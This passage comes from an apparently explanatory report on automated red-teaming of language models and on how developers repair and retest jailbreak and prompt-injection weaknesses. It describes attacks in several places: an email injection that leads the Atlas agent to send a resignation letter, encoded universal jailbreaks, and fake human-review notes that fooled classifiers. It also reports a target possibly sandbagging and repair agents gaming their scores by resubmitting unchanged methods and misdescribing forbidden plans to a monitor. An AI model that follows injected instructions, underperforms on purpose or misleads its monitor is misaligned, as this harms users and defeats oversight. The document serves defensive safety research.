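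Ge and colleagues ran four rounds and measured the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, as judged by the safety reward model:

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own, kept out of training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| A public set from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Newly written by the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

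The last row shows that the attacker's success rate rose slightly in the second round and then fell as the target improved faster. The team stopped after the fourth round, partly because so few attacks succeeded that it was hard to collect enough new training data. They suggested that further progress would need people or other attack methods. The target may still have had weaknesses that this attacker never found.

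Ge and colleagues also tried replacing their attacker with a method that adds strings of odd, ungrammatical text to harmful requests. These attacks drew the most unsafe answers in the first round but became much less effective as soon as the target had trained on them. That training barely changed how the target responded to ordinary harmful prompts. The target had apparently learned to recognise the strings, so the training was much closer to an instance fix than a class fix.

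MART's prompts were single messages. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended joint training to conversations of up to five turns. Its attacker reasons about the conversation so far before producing its next message. The attacker's reward combines success with a measure of diversity.

In a long conversation, it is hard to tell which reply caused a failure. The chatbot may call Sydney the capital of Australia in the fifth turn because it conceded too much in the second. Guo and colleagues therefore sampled two alternative replies at a given turn, continued the conversation to its end from each, and scored the endings. They then trained the chatbot to favour the reply that led to the better ending, even if both replies had looked harmless at the time.

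The experiment had three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. The attacker's average success rate against six models was 58% after the first round and 64% after the third. The final attacker's success rate against one target, Zephyr-7B, fell from 74.5% before the target's training to 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% after successive rounds. Against a second target, Llama 2 7B, it fell from 50.5% to 24%.

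Better evidence comes from attacks that were not used in training. Guo and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B with two multi-turn methods built by other researchers. After training, the methods' success rates fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%, so the target's resistance was not limited to the attacker it was trained against. It is less clear whether training increased over-refusal. A table in the paper shows fewer wrongful refusals of harmless prompts after training, while the text reports a 5.62% increase.

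OpenAI applied the same idea on a far larger scale for *GPT-Red*. In earlier, smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate rose when it discovered a strategy and fell when the target learned to resist it, and the attacker then moved on to another. Simple attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions appeared early, and more elaborate ones came later. Later versions of the attacker were also better at breaking almost every version of the target, old or new, which indicates that the attacker did not simply forget old tricks as it learned new ones.

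### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

A developer can run this kind of loop against a product already in use. ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent mode lets a language model read pages, click and type for the user. Any email or web page that the agent reads could contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find such injections.

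OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning and let it test attacks in a simulator before submitting one. The attacker drafts an injection, and the simulator plays out what the browser agent would do on reading it. The simulator returns the agent's actions and reasoning, which the attacker uses to revise the draft and try again. After several trials, it submits a final attack. This feedback gives the attacker much more information than a verdict of success or failure would. The attacker also has an advantage over outside attackers, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

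In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker places a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows the hidden instructions and sends the user's boss a resignation letter. The company says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in reports from outsiders.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that still work. The company also studies records of the attacks for ways to improve the protections around the model, such as monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. If it sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate that technique in the same process. OpenAI retrained the agent in response to one newly found class of injections and released it to all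 Atlas users with stronger safeguards.

The post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so we can't tell how much the retraining helped. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the updated agent now notices the injection in the demonstration and asks the user what to do. That shows a repair for one published attack, which even an instance fix would have achieved. To show that the update had dealt with the whole class, OpenAI would need to report how often fresh variants succeeded against the old and new agents. Fresh variants are new inputs for the same failure mode that OpenAI had not used in making the fix.

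OpenAI has since reported that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed the company's hardest direct prompt-injection test one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. But direct injections come from the person typing to the model, while the attacks on Atlas arrive through emails and web pages, so this figure doesn't supply what is missing from the Atlas post.

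### Separating the critic from the attacker

The Atlas attacker learns from the target's reasoning. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much that information helps by dividing the attacker's work into two jobs. A critic explains why the last attack failed, and a proposer writes the next one. Either the target or a separate session of the same model can do each job.

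The researchers tested agents built on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in simulated workplaces, such as a telecoms company and a customer-records system. The judge checked whether the harmful action had taken place in the simulation, so alarming text alone didn't count. Some attacks were direct requests to misuse the agent, and others were instructions hidden in material it read.

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | All attacks | Direct requests | Hidden injections |
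|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target was the better critic, probably because it still had the whole failed attempt in its context, including its instructions, tool results and reasoning. When Kang and colleagues removed only the reasoning, success rates fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. Using the target as critic helped most with hidden injections, which can fail at many points in a long task. The final action may not show where they failed.

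The target was bad at writing attacks on itself, and refusals explain only part of this. It refused in 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate session wrote the attacks. In one version of the GPT-5.1 agent, the target refused only 3.6% of the time when it wrote its own attacks, but the success rate for direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but they don't claim to know why the attacks were weaker.

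If a developer compares versions of a model and each version helps write the attacks on itself, a new version that refuses to help will appear more robust even when it is just as easy to attack. Kang and colleagues warn that measured robustness may partly reflect how the model behaves as a proposer of attacks. Using the same separate attacker for both versions would remove that source of error.

The advantage of dividing the work also appeared with GPT-5.5, on a selected subset of tasks. Using the target as critic with a separate proposer had the highest success rate in all four settings, 2.4 to 11.3 points above the alternatives. In three of the four settings, however, the target working alone beat the two separate sessions. This reverses the main result, although the paper says the ordering stayed the same. The evidence for using the target as critic is therefore stronger than the evidence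 against using it as proposer.

The size of the main effect is also uncertain, because an appendix still lists the number of tasks, runs and attempts allowed per attack as details to be added.

### Errors that the loop can reinforce

All these systems depend on the judge. A human tester who misreads one reply affects one report, but a judge can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and both models are then trained on it. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, the safety reward model both selected the training examples and graded the results. It measured a fall in unsafe answers to the team's test prompts from 31.4% to 4.8%, a drop of about 85%. Human raters measured a fall from 17.2% to 8.0%, or about 54%. Compared with the human raters, the reward model counted too many unsafe answers before the training and too few afterwards. One likely reason for the undercount is that the target had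 learned to give answers that this reward model scored highly.

An attacker can also exploit flaws in the judge. *GPT-Red* describes many ways for its attacker to cheat, such as editing parts of the task that no real attacker could reach. The researchers added automatic checks that score such attacks zero. For jailbreaks, they also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the target to translate it or change it superficially.

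Even an accurate judge can mislead the attacker if its criteria are too general. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) criticises earlier automated red teams for relying on fixed, generic criteria that often led them away from the target's weaknesses. For example, a judge that looks only for toxic language would not reward the attacker for getting the chatbot to agree that Sydney is Australia's capital.

The search can also be narrow before any training begins. Guo and colleagues built their first set of attacks from hand-made templates and acknowledge that the attacker cannot go beyond what that set covers. The search can be narrow even when a language model designs the whole red-teaming system. *AgenticRed* (2026), which takes this approach, reports that the designing models tend to produce similar designs over successive generations because they have trained on the existing red-teaming literature. Several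 automated systems that report the same weakness may therefore be no more independent than human teams that draw on the same public dataset.

Finally, an attacker and a target that train together may learn mainly about each other. *ACEA* (2026) makes this criticism of a group of recent methods, which adapt only by updating the weights of the models in training. OpenAI's researchers report a version of the problem in *GPT-Red*. When they trained an attacker without also training its target, the attacker improved mainly against that target, did worse against others and was more likely to fall back on a few strategies. If an attacker rarely succeeds against the target it trained with, that is therefore weak evidence that a different attacker, or a person, would also fail.

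## How developers repair a weakness that keeps being found

In joint training, a successful attack goes straight into the target's next round of training. When a person reports a weakness, someone at the developer first has to receive the report, reproduce the failure, judge how serious it is and pass it to a team that can act on it. That team can retrain the model, change a safeguard (a protection around or inside the model, such as a classifier that screens inputs and outputs), change the product, or accept the risk. Any of these steps can leave the weakness in place, for instance if the report goes to the wrong inbox or the repair covers only the reported example.

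### Where reports arrive

Government testers who work with a developer know whom to tell when they find a weakness, but other outsiders may not. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. At many of the vendors that had a channel, a researcher with a new jailbreak would have to guess whether a policy written for ordinary software covered it.

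Large developers divide reports among several channels. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE entries to flaws in its products covers technical security vulnerabilities and sets a target of acknowledging reports within three business days. It excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, which OpenAI asks people to report elsewhere. The company's Safety Bug Bounty pays for some safety flaws, but not for jailbreaks that only make the model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. OpenAI may also pay for a flaw outside the bounty's listed categories if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

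That last condition is easier to meet for findings that an instance fix can resolve. The finding that the chatbot gives in to false claims might not meet it, because the model learned this tendency throughout its training and no single step will undo it.

A bounty can also keep testers working on one kind of failure. OpenAI turned its biosafety bounty for GPT-5.5 into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a system's safeguards across many harmful requests. The programme moves on to each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.6, so OpenAI should learn whether the same sort of attack still works after its safeguards have changed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) have supported such bounties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public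 Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### Reproducing and rating the failure

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces one report to a repair. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

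After testing whether the bypass was real, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including an older Claude, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method worked but gave an attacker nothing new. Its best models were offline, so it had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, but anyone can check the result on other developers' models.

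Anthropic drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and its main consideration is also whether a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. The scale has levels from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0 with no further scoring.

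On this scale, a weakness can become less severe without being repaired. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero. If other tools gain the same ability, a developer could downgrade a weakness that testers still report every year.

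Repeated reports can affect the score even though the number of reports isn't part of it. If five unrelated testers find the same technique, it is probably easy to discover, and if they use it for different tasks, it is broad. Reviewers may also raise the level when no quick repair exists or when the jailbreak is more serious in combination with other unresolved findings, as with the two bugs that CAISI chained together in ChatGPT Agent.

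### Choosing a repair

Anthropic changed its safeguards by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but gives no rate for new variants. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old safeguards did. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them.

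A developer can retrain a classifier quickly because it is a smaller model, separate from the main one. But the main model remains as likely as before to answer any request that gets past the classifier. Retraining the main model, as OpenAI did for the Atlas browser agent, can make it less likely to answer such requests, but risks disrupting other behaviour. Failures in the surrounding software require a product change. Whoever receives the report will probably change the part of the system they control, so who it is assigned to can determine the kind of repair before anyone has worked out the cause.

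Sometimes the developer decides to leave the behaviour alone. Anthropic doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model), since it publishes these prompts. It also lets Fable 5 do some security work that an attacker could use, because defenders need it more. Testers can go on reporting accepted behaviours for years, and a count of repeated findings will include them unless someone has recorded the decision to accept them.

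### When patching stops being worthwhile

Varied reports can narrow down the cause of a failure. The geography teacher's message alone could mean that the chatbot is weak on geography, too respectful of experts, or inclined to agree with anyone. The physicist's message makes the first explanation unlikely, and the multiplication message, from a user who claims no expertise, counts against the second. The developer now has good reason to look at the training that rewarded agreement.

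Repetition also changes the cost. A class fix saves work when

expected number of further variants × cost of patching each one > cost of the class fix.

If a patch takes two days and a class fix takes thirty, the class fix saves time only if the developer expects more than fifteen further variants. That may seem far-fetched after a single report, but it looks likely after six different ones in a month. This comparison leaves out the harm each variant does before the developer patches it, which favours the class fix, and any over-refusal the class fix causes, which counts against it.

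### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

An early published attempt to build repeated findings into repair came from Microsoft, which used it on Phi-3, a family of models small enough for some of them to run on a phone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call it a "break-fix" cycle and divide it into five stages:

1. The developers assemble safety training data from public collections and from new examples based on the red team's feedback.
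2. They train the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary training data.
3. They run safety benchmarks and choose candidate versions.
4. Microsoft's AI red team, which works independently of the trainers, attacks the candidates.
5. The developers use the benchmark results and the red team's findings to identify remaining weaknesses, which guide the next round of training.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, and the other used well-known jailbreaks or encodings, or led up to the request over several turns. The team reported the specific risks it found to the trainers, who wrote examples to address them. The trainers used these either as sample answers for the model to imitate or as pairs of answers from which it learned to prefer the safer one, depending on which worked better.

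After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of prompts the red team had used. Haider and colleagues don't say that the prompts were new to the models. Some may have inspired the training examples, so part of the drop could come from fixes for those particular prompts. The drop does show that the cycle dealt with much of what the red team had reported.

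The cycle also had a drawback, over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless prompts. On a public test with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the mid-sized model, Phi-3-small, refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. The largest, Phi-3-medium, refused 79% of the harmful prompts and 12.4% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, refusing 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the cycle, but the comparison suggests that so much over-refusal was avoidable.

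Later work by Microsoft's red team offers some evidence that this kind of training can also improve how a model handles inputs the training never included. The team tested the next generation, Phi-3.5, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safety training had been in English only, yet Bullwinkel and colleagues report that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. They give no figures, and say less widely used languages need further study. They also observed that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to jailbreak. A repair that works in a small model could therefore fail in a bigger one.

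Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a repair can create new risks. They suggest that continuous work by attackers and defenders together (purple teaming) may do more good than a single round of red teaming. They don't expect any cycle of testing and repair to produce a model that nobody can break, and they cite a theoretical result that, for any output a language model has some chance of producing, a long enough prompt exists that will draw it out. The practical aim is to make attacks take more resources than they are worth.

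### Repeated rounds between AISI and OpenAI

In May 2025, AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks to get past the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's products to develop biological weapons. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August, but OpenAI didn't tie it to either launch. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and the meetings included the engineers who could work on specific problems.

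AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the engineering of its products, corrected faults in how its systems enforced its policies, or gave its classifiers focused training. AISI examined the products from end to end and found settings that bypassed moderation, which it would have missed by testing the model alone.

OpenAI also changed the tests during the programme. It built special configurations in response to AISI's results, so that the next attacks could test particular parts of the system. And it put together a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, by hand and with automated methods, and used them to improve its monitoring system and measure the improvement. Like any regression test, the set can't measure how well the monitor handles other jailbreaks.

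OpenAI reports that AISI judged the full moderation system to have become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags. The wording implies that AISI could still find such attacks, though doing so now took more effort and OpenAI was more likely to notice the attempt.

OpenAI gives no hours per jailbreak or flags per attempt for the early and late rounds, so the size of the change is unknown. It is also hard to translate into the experience of a real attacker, because AISI had privileges that outsiders lack:

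- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- versions of the models with some of their guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the ability to switch off some protections and test the rest separately

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts during AISI's tests. An outsider would have to guess at much of what AISI could read, and OpenAI expects its monitoring to flag anyone who tried to develop such an attack and eventually lead to a ban. AISI's successes therefore probably overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. But a ban would stop an attack only if OpenAI acted on the flags in time, and AISI couldn't test that with the banning system off.

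UK AISI confirms in a short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave it in-depth access, including unpublished details of their safeguards. It refers readers to the companies' posts for the results. AISI's wider report of December 2025 fits OpenAI's account. It found that safeguards had improved but that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025).

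### How one jailbreak led Anthropic to rebuild its safeguards

AISI and CAISI also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks. They attacked several versions before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and were in daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is unusually clear about which findings were only patched and which led to larger changes.

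Notes that falsely claimed a person had already reviewed the content could fool some early classifiers, and Anthropic patched this weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers didn't detect them. Anthropic says it responded by fundamentally restructuring its safeguards to address the underlying class of vulnerability, rather than only patching the individual attack.

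This is one of the most direct statements a developer has published that a finding moved it from fixing one instance to fixing the whole class. Anthropic attributes the decision to one discovery, though, and doesn't mention repeated reports. The testers also disguised harmful text in other ways, such as using ciphers and splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic doesn't say whether those reports came before the universal jailbreak, so the jailbreak may have been the latest sign of a weakness Anthropic already knew about, or it may have been severe enough to prompt the decision on its own.

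Anthropic's post also does not give success rates from before and after the restructuring. Anthropic says its improved detection now recognises disguised content whatever the encoding, which would be a strong result if tests with new encodings confirmed it. The government testers had recently used an automated system to refine a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that finding to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

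The access Anthropic gave testers may have helped the company see the general weakness behind the individual attacks. Testers received the design of the safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' scores as they worked. With the scores, a tester can see a disguise gradually making the classifier less likely to flag an attack. With the record, the tester can recognise an old weakness in a new form. Anthropic says that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams with continued access can find subtler problems.

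### Giving the repair work to AI agents

Daily contact with expert testers produces findings faster than a small team can devise good repairs. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduced several failures, including sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with users), with little human help. In a larger experiment that followed in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test repairs for ten failures. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Its first title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was a stronger claim.

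The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's methods and scores, and they searched for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitoring model read their code to enforce this.

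The evaluator scored each method on three to five benchmarks for the failure in question, using

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that rises from 60% to 90% on a benchmark has closed 0.75 of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when repairs are uneven. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a method that brings no improvement on one of the three scores zero. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, used three different styles of attack, so a repair for one style alone would score badly.

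Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on all ten benchmarks that the agents never saw, one for each failure, which is better evidence that a repair covers the whole class of failure. The selected repairs also helped in almost all of the simulated conversations tested, which ran for up to five turns, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for only one benchmark, the repair did not generalise. This is evidence that varied reports are useful, since a developer that trains against one form of a failure is likely to fix only that form.

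The methods also had to pass a check on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. This check doesn't measure over-refusal, which Chen and colleagues screened for only in separate experiments on larger models.

For comparison, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a repair. All had at least a year's experience in AI safety, and the average was 2.5 years. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored in the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

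The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. An agent whose method failed on one benchmark could fix the fault in its next attempt, but a human idea with the same fault scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, the luckiest would score around 8 points too high.

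In the published comparison for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while the methods of six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the strongest researcher came much closer than the human average suggests. Chen and colleagues take the contest as a case for letting agents search through many possible repairs and having people refine the promising ones, rather than as a direct comparison. That seems right, and it helps that an agent used about $4 an hour in computing, while the researchers earned $150.

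Some agents tried to exploit the scoring. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or misdescribed a forbidden plan to the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions. Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to catch.

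In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after its full training, closed 72%. The trial doesn't show that a few thousand examples could replace full alignment training, because Sonnet 5 optimised for the same auditing tool that produced these scores, and full training has to cover much more than ten failures.

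*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a danger in extending this approach to research that people find hard to check. The agents' work could look convincing but still contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoided much of that problem by choosing failures with established benchmarks. A weakness that red teamers have only just found usually has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test that the model can't easily recognise as a test. For such failures, the developer would have to change its testing before automated repair could begin.

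## How to test whether the weakness is gone

After repairing a weakness, a developer needs to know whether the fix works for the whole class of prompts that exploit it or only for the reported ones. Running the reported prompts more times makes the result depend less on luck, but the developer can only find out whether the model has memorised them by testing new prompts.

### How repeated tries add up

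Suppose a prompt makes the model fail with probability *p* each time, and the tries are independent. The model then gets through *k* tries without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one failure in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A prompt that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries, and a 99.4% chance in 100. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) compared the formula behind these percentages with records of repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models. The formula fit the results well for each of the 159 harmful requests in the records.

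The formula predicts too many failures when *p* is an average over prompts with different failure rates. If 10 of 100 prompts make the model fail half the time and the other 90 never do, the average *p* is 5%. The formula then predicts that 64 of the prompts will have caused a failure after 20 tries each. The true number is 10, because resending the other 90 never causes a failure. Smaller differences between prompts also make the prediction too high, since extra tries add little for a prompt that already causes failures often.

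The US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) found the same effect when it tested attacks that hijack AI agents. The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the institute repeated them, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. At a 57% success rate per try, the formula would give 82% after only two tries.

An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request faces that request's own *p*. The formula still holds with the average *p* for an attacker who would accept any failure by the model and picks a new prompt at random each time, because that attacker faces the average on every try.

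Schaeffer and colleagues found that a small number of very resistant prompts slow the rise of the overall success rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this pattern to forecast what many tries will do from the results of a few:

share of prompts unbroken after *N* tries ≈ share unbroken after *n* tries × (*n* ÷ *N*)ᵅ.

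The exponent α is small when many of the prompts are very hard to break. If α is 0.3, making ten times as many tries halves the number of prompts the model still withstands. A model that withstands 60 of 100 prompts after 100 tries each would withstand about 30 after 1,000 tries each.

Feng and colleagues also measured the opposite mistake, assuming that a prompt that has never worked never will. For 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, they tried each prompt 100 times and used its observed success rate to predict what share of prompts would break the model within 1,000 tries. These predictions were too low by 12 percentage points on average, while those from their own formula were off by 1.7. In one case, the observed rates led to a prediction of 67%, but 89% of the prompts broke the model.

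Rankings can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method succeeded less often than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. The same could happen with two versions of a model, so a repair that looks good on single tries may look worse when testers repeat the attack.

All of this assumes that the tries are separate attempts. If the developer has set the model to give the same reply every time, 100 resends amount to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of different replies by the number of tries. A result close to 1 means that the replies varied, but not necessarily in ways that matter.

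Testers also have to decide whether to measure if a prompt ever works or if it works reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as successful only if all *k* tries succeed, which happens with probability *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that a single try works. A prompt that works half the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries and a 3% chance of working all five times. The strict count is useful for finding stable failures, but a developer that closed every report it couldn't reproduce five times in a row would dismiss nearly all the failures that happen half the time.

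### What a clean retest rules out

Say the developer tries the repaired model 200 times and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the developer can calculate how high it could plausibly be by asking which rate would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 1.5%.

This is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of tries, a common shortcut called the rule of three, gives almost the same answer.

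Even at a success rate of 1.5% per try, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. To be confident that this attacker's overall chance is at most 5%, the developer would need about 5,840 test tries with no successes, or about 58 for each of the attacker's tries. Few human teams could manage that many, so this part of a retest usually has to be automated.

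The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may well be zero. It also covers only the kind of input the developer tested. Resending the geography message 200 times bounds how often that message works but doesn't test the physicist's message. The bound is also higher if the grader misses failures. If it catches only 76% of real failures, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, 200 tries with no flagged failures give an upper bound of about 2%.

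### Reported prompts and fresh variants

Now suppose that the developer trained the chatbot on the reported prompts and then tested both versions on those prompts and on fresh variants:

| Test inputs | Old model fails | Repaired model fails | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompts | 40 of 200 (20%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 19 points |
| Fresh variants | 40 of 200 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 8 points |

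After the repair, 95% of the failures on the reported prompts are gone, compared with 40% on the fresh variants. The repair seems to have mostly taught the model to handle the reported prompts, with some benefit for the wider failure mode.

Even that benefit is uncertain. For two groups of 200, the 95% interval for the drop is

(0.20 − 0.12) ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200),

or about 1 to 15 points. The repair could have removed most of the weakness or almost none of it. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many tests.

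Testers can narrow the interval with less testing by giving both models the same 200 variants and comparing the results for each variant. Suppose 20 variants defeat both models, 20 defeat only the old one and 4 defeat only the repaired one. The totals are still 40 and 24, but the interval now runs from about 3 to 13 points because the variants on which the models agree no longer add noise.

The same counts can be turned into effort. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses a formula for the average number of tries an attacker needs before the first success, when working through a list of recorded tries in random order:

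(number of tries + 1) ÷ (number of successes + 1).

The repair raises the number of tries an attacker needs from about 5 to 67 on the reported prompts, but only from 5 to 8 on the fresh variants, an increase an attacker would hardly notice.

To measure what the repair did, testers need to run both the old and the repaired model on the fresh variants, with the same settings and the same grader. Testing only the repaired model would save money, but its 12% failure rate on the fresh variants isn't comparable to the old model's 20% on the reported prompts. Testers reported those prompts because they worked, and new variants will usually work less often, even on a model that nobody has repaired. If the old model also failed on 24 of the 200 fresh variants, the repair did nothing for the failure mode. If it failed on 60, the repair removed more than half of the failures.

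How far a variant should be from the original depends on what the developer claims to have fixed. A reworded geography message tests very little. A message from a chemist who makes a false claim about boiling points tests whether the fix carries over to other subjects, and one from a user who insists without claiming expertise tests whether the fix addressed the suspected cause. Reporting these groups separately helps because a good average can come from the easy rewordings alone.

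### Putting the retest together

Fresh variants are one part of a sound retest. The full set, for the chatbot that gives in to false claims, might look like this:

| Part of the retest | What the developer runs | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | The reported messages, many times each | The repair doesn't hold even for these, or a later version has undone it |
| Fresh variants | New false claims, some backed by claimed expertise and some by insistence | The repair covers the reports but not the failure mode |
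| Informed testers | Attacks by people or programs that know how the repair works and can revise after each reply | Someone who studies the repair can get round it |
| Over-refusal check | Messages from users who are right, including some who correct a mistake by the chatbot | The chatbot has started to contradict people whatever they say |
| Reserve set | Variants that the people making the repair have never seen | The earlier scores were too good |

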